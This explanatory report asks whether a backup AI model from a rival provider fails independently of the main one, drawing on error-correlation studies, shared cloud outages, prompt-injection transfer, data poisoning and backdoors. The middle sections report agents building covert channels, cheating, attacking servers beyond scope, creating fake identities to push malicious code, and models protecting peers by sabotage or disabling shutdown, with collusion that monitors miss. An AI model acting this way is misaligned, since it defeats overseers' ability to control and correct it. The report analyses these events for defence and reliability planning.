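In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) varied whether models shared training data, though they used small models that predicted such things as credit risk from tables of personal data. Each test used two or three models that predicted different things about the same people. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, but the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often.

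This gap closed as the number of records grew, because two large samples from one source are nearly alike. By the same reasoning, two companies could collect entirely different web pages and still teach their models the same mistakes. Removing this cause of shared mistakes requires data from a different source, such as scans from patients and machines that A's training data did not cover.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared gaps in knowledge more directly. If some models lack a piece of knowledge that several questions need, each model should tend to get those questions all right or all wrong. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for this, the remaining pattern was barely significant, and he traced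 it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates. The result is evidence against gaps shared by some of the models. It cannot rule out a gap common to all 24, because the test relies on differences between models and they would all fail the same questions.

### Similar designs and training methods

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Any design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so models with the same design may make the same mistakes even if their training data differ.

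Jo and colleagues ran a small experiment to separate the effect of a model's method on its errors from the effect of its training data. They trained 57 models on the same US data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were small neural networks and simpler statistical models. When the researchers analyzed the forests alone and allowed for the difficulty of each case, the forests' errors seemed unrelated. But when they added the other models and 25 simulated ones to the analysis, they found that the forests shared errors that difficulty did not explain. Since all the real models had the same training data, the forests' method must have contributed to these shared errors.

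The evidence for language models is less clear-cut. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the mistakes that models make when they sort texts into categories. It measured overlap as the number of texts that both models misclassified divided by the number that at least one misclassified. Among models of the type behind chatbots, the overlap averaged 0.52 on one dataset. Between those models and RoBERTa, an older model of a different design, it was 0.24 on one task and 0.27 on another. If both models in a pair err equally often, each also misclassifies about 68% of the texts the other gets wrong when both are chatbot-type models, but only about 40% when one is RoBERTa.

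RoBERTa also learned its categories more from labelled examples of the task and less from prior training, so the comparison cannot show whether design or training caused the difference. A buyer who wants a less similar backup may not need to know which it was, but the paper warns that someone still has to decide when RoBERTa's answer should override the others'.

### Common ancestry

A company can build its model from another company's published weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or train it on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Kim and colleagues found that when two of Meta's Llama models, one for text and one that also reads images, both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as would be expected if the second was built from the first. An undisclosed link of this kind might also explain the nearly identical errors of the Google and Writer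 models.

American companies say that rivals have distilled their models on a large scale:

- OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes, it added that Chinese companies now combine copied outputs with data cleaning and further training.
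- Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as reported by Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

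These accusations come from competitors, and none of them measures how far the resulting models share Claude's or ChatGPT's mistakes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Such defences would not affect models that already exist. They also don't prevent legal distillation, and Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A hospital that buys a provider's large model as A and its small one as B should therefore expect the two to share some mistakes.

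Distillation may also pass on tendencies that are not visible in the outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired a preference for cats, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, but that later work also found it between different models when the questions covered many subjects.

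The student may also acquire a trait other than the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a related preference sometimes grew more than the one the teacher had. So a provider that screened B for A's known faults might miss what B had inherited. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. A preference for cats is very different from a tendency to miss tumours, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of retraining a model by adjusting a small set of added weights.

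Building on a shared model does not always make errors more similar. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on CLIP, a shared model trained on far more images. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the celebrity photographs. The results with text were closer to what they had expected, with failures most alike when the shared model was left unchanged.

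### Raters, contractors and benchmarks

After initial training, companies commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kinds of answers the raters prefer. If rival companies used the same contractors or gave raters similar instructions, their models could acquire the same habits. Spiro suggests that these might include habits in judging probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which models wrote programs that varied less than the programs they had learned from, especially if the models had been trained on human ratings. That fits the idea, but the study looked at variety within a single model's output, not at similarity between rival models. No published experiment appears to have compared models that differ only in their raters, so this cause remains a conjecture.

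Companies also test their models on the same standard tests, called benchmarks. Developers have less reason to correct a weakness that no benchmark detects, so rival models could be left with the same faults, though this is also an inference.

There is firmer evidence that flawed benchmarks make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on an exam called MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. The Hugging Face leaderboard uses the same exam, so some of the agreement Kim and colleagues measured there presumably came from correct answers that were marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar problem in their own answer key. They could independently check the answers to four of the 29 questions they flagged,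 and the models were right on all four. Correcting an answer key removes these false errors but doesn't make the models more diverse.

### Hard cases and accurate models

Some cases would defeat almost any reader of the image, though a different kind of scan might help.

Jo and colleagues showed that researchers who estimate difficulty from the models' own answers can mistake a weakness the models share for a hard question. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) partly avoided this problem by also using human measures of difficulty, such as how much annotators disagreed about the right label and how accurately dermatologists judged whether a skin lesion was malignant. It also found that a statistical baseline with two parameters for difficulty reproduced the models' joint failures better than one that ignored difficulty.

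Difficult cases may also explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Suppose every model fails on the same 50 of 1,000 cases, and two weak models each fail independently on 20% of the other 950. Each then fails on 240 cases and both fail on 88, so the second fails on 37% of the cases that the first fails on. If better training reduces the 20% to 1%, each fails on about 60 cases and both fail on about 50, so that share rises to 84%.

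The improved pair is safer, with 50 joint failures instead of 88, but its errors are far more alike because training removed the mistakes that only one model made. In this example, the errors converged only because the models became more accurate. This still matters to the hospital because B now corrects only about one in six of A's errors, down from nearly two-thirds.

But accuracy cannot explain all of the similarity. The clusters of models that Jo and colleagues found on Hugging Face matched who built the models more closely than how accurate they were. In the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues, many programs shared a mistake about circles that the others did not contain. A buyer could avoid that kind of shared mistake by choosing a different backup.

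### Similar internal representations

A deeper explanation is that models may come to represent their inputs in similar ways. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations grow more alike despite different designs and data, because they all approach the same statistical picture of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that how similar the models look also depends on the inputs researchers choose for the comparison.

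*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) objects that the usual measures give larger models higher scores simply because they are larger. The paper uses random shuffling to estimate the score that unrelated representations would get, and corrects for it. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs. Models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that convergence can disappear because of how the correction handles a comparison across many layers of a model, and considers overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between local and overall similarity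 hard to interpret.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, on one common measure of similarity, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared design. The paper also found that models converged most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and that the convergence did not extend to the steps by which they turn an input into an answer.

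Even if convergence were firmly established, it would not fully explain shared mistakes. Models that approached an accurate picture of the world should share right answers, so sharing wrong ones would require them to converge on something inaccurate, such as a false belief common on the web. Kim and colleagues mention similar representations as a possible mechanism behind their results but did not test it.

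### What a different provider changes

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share. His subject is software, but the list also fits the hospital.

| What A and B can share | Does a different provider change it? | Evidence that sharing it causes joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually not | Experiment with small models; inference for language models |
| Ancestry and design | Partly | Experiments with small models, with mixed results |
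| Training procedure and provider | Yes | Inference |
| Prompts, tools and search sources | No | Experiment within single models |
| Method of checking answers | No | Argument |
| Standard that answers are checked against | No | Argument, with some support from coding experiments |

According to Ghanem, using a different provider addresses the third item but only part of the second, because a rival's model may have the same design or descend from the same base. Even this may overstate the benefit, since he also says that providers evaluate their models on common tests, which belong to the third item.

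The fifth item is whether a checker learned from data or follows fixed rules or a mathematical proof. A checker that follows rules or a proof doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The sixth matters if the standard is wrong. If A and B both learned to match radiologists' reports, both would tend to miss any kind of tumour that radiologists usually miss, and a test against the same reports would count them as correct. Biopsy results would reveal the error, whichever companies had built the models.

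The hospital largely controls the fourth item. Ali found no detectable pattern in one model's errors across questions when its answers were drawn independently, but did find one when every question in a run came with the same worked examples. A hospital that gives A and B the same instructions and examples may therefore add another common cause of error, which it can remove without buying another model.

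## Can an attacker, or the AI systems themselves, cause a joint failure?

The hospital's joint failure rate of 0.25% is an average over the scans that happen to arrive, but an attacker can choose which scan to send. Someone who knew which 250 scans in 100,000 both models misread could send one of those and make both fail every time. Even if the models' errors were independent, both would still misread about 4 scans in 100,000. Diversity makes such scans harder to find, but accident statistics can't show how much harder, because nobody was looking for them when the accidents happened.

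If providers sell models A and B to anyone who pays, an attacker can also rent both and test attacks in private until one works on both. The hospital would then see only the successful attack and none of the failed attempts.

### Inputs that mislead several models

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

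Prompt injection is a common attack on today's AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

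The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. These rates are high, since an attack often failed the second time even on the model it had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten weak models worked much less often on strong ones, and none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

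If the two models at the extremes failed independently, about one attempt in 2,350 would beat both. With a transfer rate of at least 44%, about one in 450 would. This is only a rough estimate, but people made some 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 alone, so a determined group could expect to find attacks that beat both models in either case. The transfer rate also suggests that adding a weaker model B to a robust model A gives little extra protection, because an attack that beats A will often beat B too.

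One attack template, with only small changes in wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is a weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions, which changing providers would not remove. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, was vulnerable to 16% of the rerun attacks.

The contest may exaggerate the danger in some respects. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers seldom can, and they could adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on another. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning off, and newer models have since replaced several of them.

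Diversity works better against attacks tuned automatically to one model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings that a program had optimised against a small Qwen model. The strings worked on other Qwen models about a quarter to a third of the time but largely failed on other companies' models, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

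Nobody has fully explained why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks on the input itself can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the other model arranges its representations in a similar way. This would explain why doctored images that defeat one model's safety rules have seemed unable to defeat another's. It doesn't explain why the optimised strings failed to transfer, since those are ordinary input text.

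How many models an attacker must mislead also depends on how the hospital connects them. If both must approve an action, the attacker has to mislead both. If B takes over whenever A is unavailable, the attacker can wait for A to go down, or cause an outage, and then has to mislead only B.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an attacker who plants malicious content there might affect several companies' models at once. Ghanem cites experiments in which a few crafted files made a code-writing model more likely to suggest insecure code, and others showing that corrupting web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost.

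In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of four sizes. The largest model needed no more than the smallest, although it had learned from over 20 times as much text, which weakens the earlier hope that large datasets would dilute the poisoned documents. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless. It is still uncertain whether so few documents could plant something dangerous in a much larger commercial model.

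Such a behaviour might also survive later training. Ghanem mentions a preprint in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when a trigger appeared, and the model kept doing so after safety training. But they trained the behaviour in directly instead of planting it on web pages.

No published experiment appears to have traced the same planted text into several companies' models. To cause a joint failure, the text would have to get past each company's filters and affect each model in a similar way. That is harder than poisoning one model, but an attacker who fails with most companies may still succeed with the two whose models a hospital uses.

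Ordinary testing is almost useless for detecting a hidden trigger. The hospital could run A and B on 84,000 old scans without a joint failure, and both systems could still respond to a trigger that none of those scans contained. Ghanem suggests planting harmless markers in public sources and checking which models pick them up. This would show which models an attacker could reach through the same sources, but not whether anyone has done so.

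### Compromised shared software

AI services also share software, such as libraries that pass requests to models and repositories from which systems download packages. An attacker who corrupts one of these doesn't need to fool any model.

AISI came across an attempt of this kind in July 2026 while testing seven models on a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the test is weak evidence of how often a commercial system would do this. But AISI also thought that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding,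 and that people's vigilance had done more to stop them than any technical barrier.

OpenAI had a more serious internal breach the same month. Its agents gained administrator access to the repository they downloaded software from, and tried to make it deliver altered versions of the programs they were meant to attack. Investigators never saw them succeed. Neither case spread through a shared component to several AI providers, so they show that the route exists but not how much damage it would do.

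### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

All the calculations of joint failure so far assume that the channels don't influence each other while they run. This assumption failed badly in a case described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems.

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a program through one particular flaw. About 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same repository. Some found that they could send each other messages by creating folders there and writing the messages in the folder names.

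Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for a way to cheat on the test. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents ran experiments to help the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances.

On 11 July one agent found a way to read files on a server at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find clues about how the test was scored. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% that day, and about 700 took part in total. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined because it might help the group.

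Testing the agents one at a time could not have predicted this, because an agent's chance of joining depended heavily on what the others had posted. Their failures were therefore not independent. The repository acted as a common cause, much like the shared communications that the NRC forbids between diverse parts of a reactor protection system. Removing the link once was not enough. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after OpenAI rebuilt the repository and deleted the board, the agents set up another by a different method.

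The incident also shows the weakness of using a model to check related models. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but could not rule this out.

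About 95% of the agents involved ran a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore shared a developer, and they also had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR observed that agents immediately understood each other's very terse messages, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models. This shows that a hospital with ten copies of model A may have only one channel once the copies can exchange messages, but not that rival companies' systems would cooperate as readily.

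METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. METR says its report discloses any removals that were important to the conclusions.

### Systems from rival companies

There is much less evidence about rival systems. In AISI's hacking exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI says in its own account of the exercise that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

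This is the closest known case to cooperation between rival companies' models, but it involved no agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol used the token as a burglar might use a key that someone else had dropped. The effect on a backup could still be similar to that of cooperation. If A breaks into something and leaves the means of entry where B can find it, B's chance of misbehaving is no longer independent of A's.

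Models might also protect each other without exchanging messages. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by introducing errors into their work or disabling a shutdown process. If A and B both had this tendency, B could conceal A's faults without any plan between them.

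Such collusion is hard to detect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that shared training data and similar designs can make systems look coordinated when they are only alike. If A and B both call a dangerous plan safe, a hospital can't tell from their answers whether they colluded or made the same mistake. Looking inside the models may eventually help, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) concludes that no monitor yet detects a decision to collude with a low false-alarm rate.

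### Drexler's argument and the replies

Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he argued that deception succeeds only if every system that could expose it stays silent. This is harder to arrange with more systems, especially if they earn rewards for exposing each other's faults and are as different and isolated as his earlier work required.

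If ten critics are independent and each stays silent half the time, all ten will stay silent in about one case in 1,000, so a deception would rarely go unreported. But suppose a shared habit, such as protecting other models, silences all ten in a tenth of cases. Deception would then succeed at least a tenth of the time, however many critics with that habit the designers add.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code and commit to a bargain that both could verify. They would then behave like a single agent, even if they had different goals and their designers had set them against each other. If he is right, neither diversity nor isolation would be enough to prevent a joint failure. But his argument concerns systems far more capable than people, and there is no evidence that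 current models can strike such bargains.

The July incident is weak evidence against Drexler, because the agents had almost none of the differences he requires. It raises more doubt about whether his proposal is practical. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they could still communicate through an ordinary package repository. Rival systems with internet access have many more places to leave messages.

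His idea that one honest critic can stop a deception also depends on someone outside the group hearing the criticism. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

### Defences that do not depend on a second model

A rival company's model helps much more against an attack that exploits a weakness only one model has than against one that exploits a weakness both models share.

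| Threat | What a rival company's model adds | Another kind of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Text optimised against one model | Often a lot | Limits on what an agent may do |
| Instructions that exploit many models | Little, if the attack beats the more robust model | Keeping outside text from controlling the agent's actions |
| Poisoned public data | Little, if both models learned from it | Training data from a controlled source, and fixed rules or proofs |
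| Compromised shared component | Nothing, if both models use it | Separate software, and review by people |
| Cooperation between copies | Probably a lot, but nobody has tested it | Isolation that the agents cannot alter |

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the surrounding system so that outside text cannot control what an agent does. A hospital could let a model read patients' letters but give it no means of changing their prescriptions. This protects patients even if every model would follow a hidden instruction in a letter. After the July attack, OpenAI likewise concluded that security controls must be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation.

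Hidden instructions can't change the result of a fixed rule or a mathematical proof, but these checks cover only faults that someone has defined. An attack might also compromise every automated check inside a system, so Ghanem leaves the last-resort halt to people.

People can be deceived too, and the agent in AISI's test tried hard to deceive the project's maintainer. To refuse the code, someone still had to be able to read it well enough to see that something was wrong. A project that left all code review to AI systems could have added a second model, but the agent was also planting instructions for any AI system that might read them.

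## Do rival AI services share suppliers, and do they go down together?

A second AI system should be most useful when the first has an outage, since it then matters little that the two make many of the same mistakes. But the second system has to be running at that moment, and rival AI services rely on many of the same suppliers.

### What rival services share

When a hospital sends a scan to an AI service, the request travels over a network, a login service checks who sent it, and a routing system chooses which machines will handle it. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which the provider may own or rent from a cloud company. Some customers also use a gateway, a service that passes requests to several models and switches to another when one fails.

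A fault in any of these layers can make a working model unavailable. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026, routine maintenance at an infrastructure provider spread to the wrong network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. After services had begun to recover, the provider's automatic defence against floods of hostile traffic switched on in other regions and dropped traffic there too. ChatGPT and the interface that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models had errors over almost seven hours.

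Two days earlier, unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider had disrupted a database behind OpenAI's login service. Some people could not sign in, though those already signed in could carry on. On 19 July, cloud maintenance cut the capacity of another identity service, and OpenAI needed about an hour to restore ChatGPT fully. A hospital could not have found these weak points by testing how well a model read scans.

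OpenAI and Anthropic also rent infrastructure from some of the same companies. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and OpenAI has signed contracts with all three. Few other companies run clouds of this size. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of what UK customers spent on cloud infrastructure.

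A provider that spreads its models over several clouds is less likely to lose all its capacity at once. But the more clouds each provider uses, the more likely two rivals are to share one. Both rivals can therefore become more reliable while their remaining failures become more closely linked.

The chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and Google's. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so providers would run short of replacements only gradually. A fault in the software that controls Nvidia's chips could do damage much faster, although providers that also use Google's or Amazon's chips would have some protection.

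A gateway makes the hospital less dependent on A, but if the gateway fails, neither A nor B can receive scans through it. The link between the Space Shuttle's two flight programs caused a similar problem.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had overlapping outages. The table combines reports from ITPro, Xinhua (*Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026) and Engadget (*SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026).

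| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | Between 9:15 and 9:55 | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17; no cause given for later errors |

The times for ChatGPT are the least certain because two copies of OpenAI's status posts, both titled *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), differ. IsDown's copy lists the first notice at 7:43 and a remedy in place by 8:17, while Pulsetic's lists them at 7:58 and 8:50. The copies may describe different incidents, since Xinhua reported that OpenAI recorded a second period of errors after the first.

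Some of the services failed only in part. By 8:49, most Claude models had recovered, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had not (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). OpenAI said its routing error had locked out some users. Even so, Downdetector, a site that collects outage complaints, received over 340,000 about ChatGPT, the most in more than a year (International Business Times, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*).

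Some news reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth service that went down. Users did complain about it, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that Google had not acknowledged an incident and that Google's record of cloud problems showed none for Gemini that day. Complaints are weak evidence of an outage because people who cannot reach one chatbot may blame others too.

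All three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). That period runs from the start of ChatGPT's problems to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT was unusable only until OpenAI corrected the routing error, the overlap was 34 minutes.

These times give a rough estimate of how likely a backup was to fail a Claude customer while Claude was having problems that day. Claude had problems for 173 minutes. Grok was down for all but the first seven of them, so it was almost useless as a backup. ChatGPT had no reported trouble for 80 of those minutes, or 139 if only the routing error counts, so it was available for between 46% and 80% of the time a customer might have needed it. One bad morning is little evidence about ordinary outages, when rivals usually stay up. A hospital could make the same calculation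 over a year by sending its main and backup services a test request every minute, which would be more reliable than using their status pages.

### Three explanations

ITPro reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google showed no cloud failures that day, and Cloudflare, a network company that many websites rely on, said its services were running normally. These companies, which carry much of the internet's traffic, had been the first suspects. CircleID adds that the three AI companies might still share a supplier that doesn't appear on public status pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside company when WIRED asked them.

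A shared site is a better explanation for Claude and Grok. Their problems began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the failure in Memphis. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent "all of the compute capacity" at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes messages telling Claude users that the service was overloaded, which a sudden loss of machines would produce. Only some Claude models stayed down for long, which is also consistent with a shared site because Anthropic has other suppliers.

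But if Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else, so a failure inside that data centre would not explain both outages. Something that serves several buildings, such as a power supply or a network connection, would have had to fail. SpaceXAI hasn't said which building lost service or which partners it meant, and Anthropic hasn't named the supplier of the infrastructure that failed.

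Memphis also doesn't explain ChatGPT's problems, which began 80 minutes after Claude's. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT as their backup and overloaded it. This fits the order of events but not OpenAI's explanation. Many ChatGPT users received a "404" error, which normally means that a server can't find the requested page. That suggests misdirected traffic more than an overloaded service.

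But the two causes can combine. On 14 July, a routing change at OpenAI sent web traffic to too few machines, which overloaded. If extra users had arrived from Claude and Grok on 3 September, a routing mistake could have done more damage than usual. OpenAI's traffic records for the 80 minutes before the failure would show whether those users arrived.

The remaining possibility is coincidence. Suppose each service has one two-hour outage a week, at a random time. All three would be down together about once in 45 years, so three unrelated failures would be very surprising. But if Memphis took down both Claude and Grok for three hours, only ChatGPT's failure would have to be a coincidence. Its weekly outage would overlap theirs about 3% of the time, or about 10% if outages happened only in the 50 busiest hours of the week.

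One such outage a week is a plausible assumption, since OpenAI's incident reports describe four outages between 14 and 23 July. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports an earlier overlap, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed on one morning in June 2024 while Gemini mostly kept working. Given what the companies have disclosed, the most likely explanation for the later overlap is that Claude and Grok shared a site and ChatGPT failed at the same time by chance, but nobody has confirmed either part.

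None of the three companies had published a detailed account of the cause by the following day. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its record of the incident, but evidence from one company can't establish what happened at the other two. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without clear explanations customers can't judge how likely a repeat is. He recommended that customers use several models and trace which suppliers those models depend on.

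### When the backup receives everyone's customers

Whether or not extra users overloaded ChatGPT that morning, a backup arrangement can itself cause two services to fail together. When model A goes down, its customers send their work to model B, which may not have enough machines for all of them. This load transfer can make B fail even if it shares no supplier, code or data with A.

Suppose three providers normally serve 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, and each can handle 20% more than its usual load. The smallest one fails, and all its customers move to the other two in proportion to their size. Each of the others then faces 25% more demand than usual, and both overload. In general, if a provider with a share s of the market fails and a fraction f of its customers move, the others need spare capacity of

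f × s / (1 − s)

In the example, if the smallest provider failed, the two larger ones could accept up to 80% of its customers. If the largest failed, the other two could accept only 20% of its customers. These numbers are invented because providers don't publish how much spare capacity they keep.

Software can add to the load by resending failed requests. OpenAI reported that such retries temporarily increased traffic during an earlier outage. If software resends each failed request twice, a slightly overloaded service can soon receive far more requests than its customers meant to send.

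There is little direct evidence of how many customers switch to a rival during an outage. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* said that Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot became busier during an earlier ChatGPT outage, but gave no figures. The number may still be small, because an application built for one provider can switch automatically only if engineers have prepared it to, as Ticong notes. If the proposal became popular, many more organisations would prepare their software, and it would switch within seconds. Past outages would then be a poor guide, since B may have survived A's earlier failures only because few customers had a backup.

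The hospital would not discover this problem by testing B on a quiet day. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can do the same task through the backup without asking for new access or waiting for engineers. This tests the hospital's own connections, passwords and instructions well, but it adds only one customer's work to B.

A better protection is a contract that reserves capacity at B for the hospital alone. Without one, B's provider may well serve its regular customers first. But the hospital would have to pay for machines that sit idle most of the time, which would reduce the proposal's cost advantage over human backups.

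### Providers that withdraw on purpose

A provider can also stop offering a working model, or a government can order it to.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. News coverage treated it mainly as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether paying customers lost any service. But a hospital whose backup relied on one of these models to work with its records system would have had to ask whether it was still allowed to use the model. A provider might make such a decision overnight, and customers would have no technical way to reverse it.

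A company can also end one customer's access for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, and proposed 12 November as the date. Six days later, the September outage disrupted Cursor, which blamed the failures of Grok and Claude. Cursor had seemed well protected by using several providers, but it had trouble with two of them on one morning while preparing to lose a third. OpenAI at least gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, which is enough time to test a replacement.

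Governments have so far mostly acted against one provider at a time. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Rival chatbots could have replaced it, but a ruling about how companies collect training data might apply to them too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are all American companies, so a single US law or export order could cut a European hospital off from all three. No government appears to have done this. A hospital worried about this would gain more from choosing a model built in another country than from adding a second American one.

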